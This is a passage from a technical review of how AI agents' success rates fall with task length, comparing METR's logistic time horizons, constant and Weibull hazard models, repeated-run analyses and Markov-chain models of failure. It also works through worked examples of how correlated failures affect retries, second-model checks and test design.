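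### From success rates to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 21 tasks without such times, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

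For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. With t for the length, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. The odds are even when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer, and when β is 1, doubling the length halves the odds. (This β and the k below are unrelated to the same letters in earlier formulas.) An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), or a quarter of h when β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 0.77 and 1.

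METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines them as the task lengths at which an agent "is predicted to succeed" at the given rate. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is therefore a prediction from the curve, and the agent may have solved more or less than 80% of the tasks that take about 27 minutes. Failures on much shorter tasks flatten the curve and can lower the 80% horizon. METR (2026) adds that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

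### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler law for the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that the hazard is the same in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human time. The chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h),

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

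Ord's law has one parameter and METR's has two, but in Ord's informal comparison his law fits the curves of six agents about as well. The two laws nearly agree on short tasks and differ on long ones. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes 90% of the time lowers its success rate to 82% under METR's law and 81% under Ord's. Doubling the length of a task that it completes 10% of the time lowers the rate to 5% under METR's law and 1% under Ord's.

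Ord suggests that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not good at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons, 0.25, is within the margin of error of the 0.32 Ord predicted.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon

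Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't seem to fit a constant hazard. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes and the chance of success on a 27-minute task at 94%.

The ratio is much less certain than it looks from the two figures. METR (2026), which announces a newer suite, gives a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for this 50% horizon. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. METR later corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). If the correction lowered this one by the full 20% and left the 80% horizon unchanged,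 the ratio would still be only 0.12.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's public data with a different procedure and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, with a slope very close to 1. That implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, and the ratio of the two horizons is 0.25, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fit roughly agrees with METR's on the 80% horizon but differs by a factor of two on the 50% horizon, which depends on a small number of long tasks. Opus 4.5 alone is therefore weak evidence against a constant hazard.

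### A hazard that appears to fall

A broader challenge to the constant hazard came from looking at all the models together. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times,

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s is a time scale, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes with time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, and an agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human professionals had a value of about 0.37. He took the lower human value as a sign that people correct their errors better than agents do.

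Ord accepted Hamilton's result and withdrew his own hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. If the Weibull curve were exact, a ratio of 0.09 between the horizons would need a κ of about 0.48, but the fitted κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other agents.

The table compares the three laws for agents with the same 50% horizon. The Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) and METR's curve (β = 0.83) are equally steep at that horizon because of these parameter values.

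| Task length, as a share of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 96% | 98% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are close where METR has plenty of data, and Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models. But on tasks a thousandth as long as the horizon, the Weibull predicts more than three times as many failures as the logistic. In the fits that Ord cites, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. He warns that he estimated two correlated parameters from limited data.

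Another problem with the human figure is that METR paid its professionals in a way that rewarded them for giving up early on a task and moving to another, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Such early exits would make the hazard look high at the start of a task and lower later, whether or not people are good at correcting errors.

### Why the curve cannot settle the question

Zhao's November 2026 paper argues that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for an agent. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can therefore produce the same curve as tasks whose hazard falls.

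The simplest case takes one line of algebra. Suppose that the hazard is constant within every task but varies from task to task, and that these hazards λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h. The average chance of success on tasks of length t is

∫ e^(−λt) · h · e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. The variation it needs is not extreme. With an h of 60 minutes, the middle half of the tasks have half-lives between 30 minutes and 2 hours 25 minutes. An analyst who took the curve to describe a single typical task would conclude that the hazard is 1 in 60 per minute at the start and half that after an hour. In fact it never changes within any task. The apparent decline arises because the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from tasks with a low hazard, much as the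 requests that a model has refused many times are mostly those it rarely complies with.

Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have known the effect for decades. Zhao turns it into a precise bound. He lets the chance of success on task i be

p_i = exp(−Z_i · (t_i/s)^k),

where Z_i is the task's difficulty relative to others of its length and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. He puts no restriction on how Z varies, except that it must vary in the same way at every length. METR's curve with slope β can then come from any k that is at least β, and from no smaller one. A Weibull curve with shape κ can likewise come from any k of κ or more.

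Averaging over different tasks can only flatten the curve, so Hamilton's values of 0.6 to 0.9 are lower bounds on k. They are compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. Zhao also simulated tasks whose hazards were each constant but differed from one another, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, which would indicate a clearly falling hazard under Hamilton's method.

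If a language model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is at most 1 and the hazard within tasks could be constant. If it is more than a quarter, β is above 1 and only a rising hazard fits Zhao's model. METR's figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of 0.58, which allows anything from a clearly falling hazard to a steeply rising one. Zhao's own fit gives a β of 1.0, which allows only a constant or rising hazard.

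### What two runs of the same task add

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves the others, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed equals the single-run success rate. If the tasks are all equally hard for the agent, that chance is the square of the single-run rate.

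With a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the single-run chance at 2t, however hazards vary across tasks, since getting through two separate one-hour runs is as hard as getting through a single two-hour task. In general, Zhao shows that the chance of a double success equals the single-run chance at 2^(1/k) · t. The multiplier 2^(1/k), or stretch factor, is 2 for a constant hazard, more than 2 for a falling one and less than 2 for a rising one. It is 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task.

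The next table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8. The last column is the square of the single-run rate, and the others come from Zhao's formula.

| Task length | One run succeeds | Both succeed: each task always or never solved | Both succeed: rising hazard (k = 2) | Both succeed: constant hazard | Both succeed: falling hazard (k = 0.8) | Both succeed: all tasks alike |
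|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 43% | 36% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 6% |

Every column has the same single-run rates, so no amount of single-run data could distinguish these agents. Their chances of a double success differ, but in places by only a few percentage points. A constant hazard and a mildly falling one are especially hard to tell apart.

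Zhao estimates the chance of a double success on a task as the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 pairs are double successes, or 54%. Squaring the success rate would give 56%. That method's estimates are slightly too high on average because it also pairs each run with itself.

### The results for METR's models

Zhao applied this to both public releases of METR's data. The older release covers 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs. The newer one covers 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs, and 155 of its tasks also appear in the older one. He kept only models with repeated attempts on at least 60 tasks, which left 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer.

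Zhao found no evidence, for any model, that the hazard falls within a task. He repeated the analysis many times with different subsets of tasks, weights and pairs of runs, and no 95% interval for the stretch factor was entirely above 2. He notes that failing to detect a falling hazard does not show that there is none. Many of the intervals are wide enough to include 2.

The results suggest the opposite for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in his fits. The table shows his estimates for these models converted into stretch factors, using only pairs of runs that METR started at different times, for a reason given below.

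| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15 to 1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13 to 1.70) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09 to 1.45) | 1.36 (1.17 to 1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.73) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02 to 1.52) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.59 (1.29 to 2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21 to 1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21 to 2.07) |

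In the older release, the intervals for all five models are below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, the intervals for three of five are below 2. Zhao quotes a related analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the hazard were constant, that length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, but on average across models it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. This also fits a rising hazard, but it comes from the same runs, so it is not independent support.

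Results from the newer release depend on how METR obtained the human times. With all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models have intervals below 2. With only the tasks that people were timed completing, none of the ten do, and with only the tasks whose times METR estimated, none of six do. Smaller samples explain some of this because they give wider intervals, but the median stretch factor across all eligible models also rises, from 1.58 with every task to 1.72 with measured times and 1.97 with estimated times.

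The median for all tasks is lower than the median for either the tasks with measured human times or those with estimated times, though a simple average of the two would fall between them. The comparison is loose because only 13 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Pooling the two groups can distort the estimate when the mix of tasks changes with length, as it does here. METR reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the newer suite that last eight hours or more, so the long tasks mostly have estimated times, while the short ones mostly have measured times. Zhao names this difference as a possible cause of the lower median but has not confirmed it.

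### What the results assume

Zhao lists his assumptions next to the results and says that the data cannot verify them. The main ones are:

- Runs of the same task are independent, apart from the task itself. If runs launched together share a faulty server, they will agree more often, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches, separated by at least an hour between start times.
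- Tasks vary in difficulty to the same extent at every length.
- METR did not decide how many times to rerun a task in a way that depends on both its difficulty and its length. In one of Zhao's examples, this kind of selection moved the stretch factor from a true value of 2 to 3.3.
- METR's logistic curve is the right shape for the single-run rates.
- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and without it the word "hazard" does not describe anything that happens during a task.

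Zhao checked the first of these by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, and found no sign overall of extra agreement within batches. However, the test would rarely detect a modest correlation, and it was almost uninformative for the strongest models in the older release. Those models' apparent rising hazard would disappear if the leftover correlation between runs were between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the model. The test cannot rule out correlations that large.

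He can infer the direction of the hazard without the Weibull form, because the stretch factor is at least 2 whenever the average hazard never rises with length. The Weibull form itself has weaker support. The rate at which three runs all succeed gives a second estimate of k, which differed significantly from the first for 5 of 20 models in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one. Random errors in the human times would probably bias the stretch factor upwards, so they are unlikely to explain a rising hazard. The intervals treat each model separately and do not allow for the number of tests.

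### Two readings of a rising hazard

One reading is that agents become more likely to fail as they work through a task, for instance because earlier mistakes cause later ones. That would match the controlled tasks, where the error rate per step rose with length and when errors were planted.

The other reading does not require the agent to change during a run. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Human time would then be a poor measure of how much work the agent has to do, and the hazard would seem to rise because it is measured in human time.

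Independent evidence suggests that human time is an uneven scale of task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs, then compares it with human time. Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves, which allow for this flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures it used. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two sets of curves are nearly the same.

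Part of the flat stretch may come from how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks and found that they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads the same instructions almost instantly. The flat stretch cannot explain all of Zhao's findings, because his results for the strongest models mostly held when he dropped tasks under eight minutes.

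The two readings can't be distinguished with METR's data, because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao proposes taking one long task, giving agents longer and longer opening sections of it, and running each version several times. If agents become more likely to fail in each added section, even when the sections are equally hard, something that accumulates during the run must be responsible. Inserting errors into some runs would then show whether the agent's own mistakes are the cause, as editing the records did for adding numbers.

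### Tasks that agents almost always or never solve

The most direct evidence on repeated runs comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who counted how often an AI's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed. If METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of runs. It happened in 83%.

The 60% is already high because many tasks are far shorter or far longer than an agent's horizon, so the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The newer release has about four runs per set if every AI attempted every task. Four independent runs all have the same result 12.5% of the time if the chance of success is 50%, 66% if it is 90%, and 96% if it is 99%. For 83% of sets to have matching results, the actual chances must be closer to 0 or 1 than METR's curve predicts from human time. Tasks of the same length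 therefore differ a great deal in difficulty, and an agent's result on one run is a good guide to its result on the next.

Zhao's estimates allow a rough calculation of how good a guide. Take a task at Opus 4.5's 50% horizon in his fit to the older release. His estimates imply that two runs both succeed 43% of the time. After one success, the next run therefore succeeds about 85% of the time, and after one failure only about 15% of the time. If every task at that length had a 50% chance, both figures would be 50%. (The calculation inherits his assumptions, and the wide interval for Opus 4.5 applies to it as well.)

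Different models also tend to find the same tasks easy or hard. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete. Some of that correlation comes from task length, since every model does worse on longer tasks. But models also differ in which tasks they find hard. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a difficulty shared by all the AIs and still needed an extra term for the agreement between runs of the same AI on the same task.

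Runs could also agree because they share the same conditions. An agent that samples at a low temperature may repeat nearly the same steps each time, so it might fail a task in every run yet succeed with differently worded instructions. The agreement would still hold for anyone who runs that agent with the original instructions, but it would be weaker evidence about the task itself.

In METR's data, at most 17% of the sets of runs include both successes and failures, so outcomes differ mainly between tasks. This is evidence against a failure-rate model with a single rate for all tasks of the same length. It is also evidence against a regime that an agent enters by chance during a run, because such a regime would make some runs of a task fail and others succeed, as happened on an identical task in Vending-Bench. The outcomes in METR's data are mainly a mixture of tasks that an agent nearly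 always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails.

An agent may still switch into a distinct failure mode during the failed runs. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed by repeating actions that had not worked. Among 32 failed runs by the later model o1, only 2 failed this way, while 16 ended because the agent gave up too soon. If a task reliably drives an agent into a loop, every run would fail in the same way and the set would still be unanimous. A tester could check for this by reading several failed runs of the same task to see whether the agent gets stuck at the same point each time.

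## How the choice of model changes an estimated risk

After measuring a failure rate, an analyst still has to choose a model of how failures combine over several attempts, over a long run, and under untested conditions. Four kinds of model cover most of the patterns in the evidence. Even with exactly the same average failure rate, their estimates of the probability of a repeated failure can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

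### Four models

The simplest one starts from a base rate p₀ and multiplies its odds by a factor for each condition, as the later methods for human operators do:

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · k₁ · k₂ · …

One factor might stand for a long context and another for an unfamiliar tool.

A logistic curve replaces the list of factors with a quantity that varies continuously, such as task length t:

p = 1 − c/(1 + (t/h)^β).

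With c = 1, this is METR's curve, but it gives the probability of failure instead of success. A c slightly below 1 allows for failures on tasks that should be trivial. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests c = 0.995, a value loosely inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.

In a mixture, each kind of case has its own failure rate p₁, p₂ and so on, and makes up a share w₁, w₂ and so on of all use. The chance that r attempts at one randomly chosen case all fail is

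w₁p₁^r + w₂p₂^r + …

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average.

The last model has a small set of states. Let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving between unfinished states in one step, let s hold the chance of finishing successfully from each state, and let v mark the starting state. The chance of success within d steps is then

R(d) = v · (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) · s.

Each term is the chance that the run is still going after that many steps and then succeeds on the next one. (I is the identity matrix, which stands for zero steps.)

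| Model | Data it needs | Next attempt at the same case after a failure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate times factors | A base rate per type of task and the effect of each condition | Fails at the same rate as before | Conditions that interact, and differences between cases under the same conditions |
| Logistic curve | Results across the range of lengths where the rate changes | Fails at the same rate as before | Differences between cases of equal length |
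| Mixture | Several runs on each of many cases | Fails more often, because the case is probably a bad one | Changes during a run, and kinds of case missing from the tests |
| States | Records of every step, with a label for each | Depends on whether the run continues or starts afresh | Differences between tasks, unless each kind of task has its own probabilities |

In their fuller model of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian combine a logistic curve, which sets an AI's expected success rate on a task, with a beta distribution, which spreads the actual rate around it. They call the usual assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong", but add that the success curves may still be right. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence may therefore estimate the average success rate correctly but be far off on the chance of repeated failures.

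### Three risks behind one average

Suppose that an assistant fails on about 1% of requests, and consider three ways this could come about.

- Every request has a 1% chance of failing.
- Failures depend on the context, such as the language of a document or the tool in use. In 98% of contexts requests fail 0.1% of the time, and in the other 2% they fail 45% of the time.
- Any session can fall into a bad state in which 45% of requests fail, while outside it 0.1% do. A session enters the state with a probability of about 0.1% per request and leaves it with a probability of 5%, so in the long run it is in the bad state for 2% of requests.

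| | Same rate everywhere | Bad contexts | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate just after a failure, same session | 1% | 41% | 39% |
| Failure rate just after a failure, new session | 1% | 41% | 0.1% |
| Three failures in a row, same session | 1 in a million | 1.8 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| Three failures in a row, new session after each | 1 in a million | 1.8 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

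A tester who tries each request once sees only the first row. If some contexts are bad, the chance of three failures is 0.02 × 0.45³, about 1,800 times the chance under a uniform rate. A single failure raises the probability that the context is bad from 2% to 90%, so the second attempt often fails too.

There is a general formula behind the second row. If p is the average failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same case, then the chance that the second attempt fails after the first has failed is

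p + ρ(1 − p).

In the example with bad contexts, ρ is 0.4. At low failure rates the second term dominates, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. One variant that METR fitted to its data sets ρ to 0.1, apparently for convenience. With that value, a 1% failure rate would rise to 11% after one failure.

Knowing that failures come from a mixture is not enough to predict repeated failures. The mixtures compared here all have a 1% average failure rate, but the chance of a second failure after a first is 2%, 11% or 41%, depending on the mixture. The 2% comes from the mixture of constant hazards that reproduces METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, on tasks short enough for the agent to succeed 99% of the time. In that mixture, the correlation between runs grows with task length. It is close to 0 on very short tasks, one third at the 50% horizon, and approaches one half on very long tasks.

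### Retries, second checks and test runs

If every request has a 1% chance of failing, three attempts reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in a million. With bad contexts it takes 13 attempts, because each attempt in a bad context fails 45% of the time. Changing whatever makes the context bad would help more than retrying. If rewording the request or switching tools amounts to drawing a new context at random, a second attempt after a failure fails 1% of the time instead of 41%.

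Retries help only when someone notices the failure. When a single failure does the harm, as when a language model complies with a dangerous request, repeated attempts help the attacker, and the uniform-rate model now gives the higher risk. Over 100 attempts in one context, the chance of at least one failure is 63% with a uniform rate and 11% with bad contexts. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, prove the general result. Whenever attempts share a hidden condition that affects their success, the chance that they all succeed, or all fail, is higher than independence implies, and the chance of at least one success, or at least one failure, is lower. An analyst who assumes independence to be cautious about jailbreaks will therefore be too optimistic about retries.

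The same arithmetic applies to a second model that checks the first one's work. Suppose the checker also misses 1% of problems, with the same pattern of good and bad contexts.

| Overlap between the two models' bad contexts | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 53,000 |
| Half | 1 in 490 |
| All | 1 in 250 |

If the failures were independent, the figure would be 1 in 10,000. The checker's error rate is the same in every row, so measuring how much protection it gives requires testing both models on the same cases. Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee independence, since the models in METR's data tended to fail on the same tasks.

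Testers often run 300 tests and, if none fails, report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This works because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only 5% of the time. In the example with bad contexts, it still works if each test uses a different context. With 30 contexts and ten runs each, the chance of a clean result rises to 40%, and with three contexts and 100 runs each it is 70%. In a standard formula from survey statistics, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per context, gives the number of single runs, each in its own context, that would be equally informative about the average. The 300 runs are as informative as 65 single runs in the second design and 7 in the third.

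Running many different contexts is thus best for estimating the average, but only repeated runs of the same context reveal a mixture. A compromise that takes few extra runs is to run 1,000 contexts once and then rerun the ten or so that fail. A uniform failure rate would produce about 0.1 failures in the ten reruns on average, while a mixture with bad contexts would produce about four. The average should exclude the reruns, because their contexts were chosen for having failed. This design can still miss rare bad contexts. If only one context in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 will include none about 90% of the time.

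### A Markov chain fitted to agent records

Tran-Truong and Le apply the model with states to agents. Their method describes every step in the record of each run by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into states, typically five or six, and counts how often one state follows another. It adds one to every count so that moves absent from the data don't get a probability of zero. Each run ends in success or fatal failure, and the formula for R(d) gives the chance of success within any number of steps.

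Suppose that, in such a model, a working agent has a 4% chance of finishing the task and a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step, while a stuck agent has a 5% chance of getting free and a 5% chance of failing for good. The agent then succeeds within 20 steps 52% of the time, within 50 steps 79% of the time, and eventually 89% of the time. Halving the chance of getting stuck would raise the chance of eventual success to 94%, and so would tripling the chance of getting free. A developer could compare the two improvements before building either. Tran-Truong and Le derive a bound on the effect of small changes like these and recommend using it to choose which changes to put through a new round of testing.

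The formula is valid only if the next state depends on the current one and not on earlier states. To check this, Tran-Truong and Le compare the predicted and observed numbers of steps in successful runs, and test whether a chain that also remembers the previous state fits better after a penalty for its extra parameters. They accept the model only if it passes both checks. In simulations, the combined check accepted all 30 data sets that came from a simple chain and rejected all 15 that came from a chain with longer memory. The step-count comparison alone would have accepted those 15.

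These checks are useful, but the evidence so far shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. In the main validation, Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks from chains they had built themselves. They fitted the model to half of the runs and predicted the success curve for the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. They say this does not prove that real agents behave like such a chain. The real benchmark records available to them lacked the necessary detail about each step.

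The check on step counts also covers only successful runs, so it could miss failed runs that loop for much longer than the chain predicts. Labels based on tools are another weak point, because if an agent's tenth identical search gets the same label as its first, the chain gives both the same chance of success. The features therefore have to mark repetition.

Data from real agents suggest a more basic problem with treating all runs as independent runs of one chain. Under that assumption, the chance that k runs all succeed would be the single-run success rate to the power k. Khanal and colleagues cite figures from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, on which GPT-4o succeeded at retail tasks 61% of the time on one try but only 25% of the time on all of eight tries. They rightly present the drop as evidence of unreliability, but eight independent runs would all have succeeded only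 1.9% of the time (0.61⁸). So the tasks must differ widely in difficulty.

A beta distribution that matches both figures (α = 0.84, β = 0.53) implies that about 9% of the tasks would fail on all eight tries, compared with 0.05% if the runs were independent. Tran-Truong and Le suggest a warning sign for this problem, which is the gap between the observed rate of repeated success and the single-run success rate raised to the number of runs. Here that gap is 23 percentage points, so a single chain for all retail tasks would be the wrong model. A separate chain for each level of difficulty might do better, and Tran-Truong and Le name mixtures of chains as future work.

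### Forecasts at high reliability

Zhao cites a preprint by Mahendrakar (2026), *Three hazards under one horizon*, which compares a constant hazard, an error rate that worsens with each step, and METR's logistic curve. Mahendrakar argues that the choice among them barely affects the trend in 50% time horizons but affects every forecast at high success rates.

The next table reproduces this point for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It shows the task length at which each curve gives a higher success rate, using the same slopes as the earlier comparison of these laws.

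| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic (β = 0.83) | Same logistic, success capped at 99.5% | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 75 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 62 seconds | 11 seconds | never | 0.8 seconds |

The curves' horizons differ by about a factor of two at 80% success, but by a factor of 17 at 99%. Moss (2026) estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that horizons double every 4.3 months. If all horizons grow at that rate and each curve keeps its shape, the 50% horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours after 16 months, whichever curve is right. The 99% horizon reaches one hour after 11 months with a constant hazard, 19 with the logistic, 24 with the capped logistic and 28 with the Weibull.

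METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting its own data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on held-out families of tasks, but several others, including the Weibull, were close behind, so this test gave little basis for choosing among them. For the 50% horizon, METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

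A few easy tasks can strongly affect the estimates. In one check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was now strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Failures on very short tasks flatten the whole fitted curve, which also stretches it at the long end. Capping predicted success at 99.5% avoids some of this, but the cap then determines the estimated failure rate on easy tasks, and few benchmarks have enough easy tasks to measure that rate.

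Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which adds to the uncertainty. Moss estimated the difficulty of every METR task and compared two definitions of an 80% horizon. The first is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The second is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 21 minutes under the first and 0.8 minutes under the second, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. The second definition is the relevant one for most users, and it gives a shorter horizon because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

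METR's staff disputed the size of this gap in the comments. They said that METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so the spread in difficulty already affects the slope, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed their method. One METR statistician had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This seems likely to explain at least part of the gap, since METR finds that only 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true length. Still, two careful analyses of much the same runs give 80% horizons that differ by roughly an order of magnitude, and a safety argument would usually need a success rate far above 80%.

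### Tests that separate the models

Four kinds of test can tell the models apart. The table lists what an analyst should see under each model.

| Test | Factors or logistic curve | Mixture | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same task several times from the start | Results vary between runs as in independent coin tosses | Most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail | Some runs of a task go wrong early and stay wrong, and others never do |
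| Compare steps after an error with steps after a success, at the same point of the same task | No difference | No difference | More errors after an error |
| Reset the session after a failure and try again | No change | No change | The failure rate returns to its starting level |
| Run one task at several lengths | The rate follows the fitted curve | Each task has its own, usually steeper, curve | The chance of failure at a given step rises early in the run, then levels off |

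Repeated runs are the easiest test and need no record of individual steps. As with METR's data, near-identical runs can make a task look more all-or-nothing than it is, so the tester should vary the wording of the instructions between runs.

The second test is the comparison described at the start. It is more convincing if the tester also plants errors in the record, as researchers did with sums and counts.

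A reset can clear three things: the text the model reads, the files and systems the agent has changed, and the instructions the software supplies. Clearing them one at a time shows which one makes the failure persist. If an agent recovers when its history is cleared but its files are not, the fault was in the text. If it recovers only when the files are restored too, shorter sessions will not be enough, and the software needs a way to undo the agent's actions.

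Running one task at several lengths is the hardest of the four to arrange, because most real tasks have only one length. Using progressively longer opening sections, as Zhao proposes, would get around this, as long as the tester repeats the runs at each length.

Two of these tests are enough to separate the three versions of the 1% example. After each failure, the tester sends the same request once more in the same session and once in a new one. Collecting ten failures takes about 1,000 requests and gives ten repeats of each kind. A uniform failure rate would produce, on average, about 0.1 further failures in each group of ten. Bad contexts would produce about four in each group, and a bad state would produce about four in the continued sessions and almost none in the new ones.
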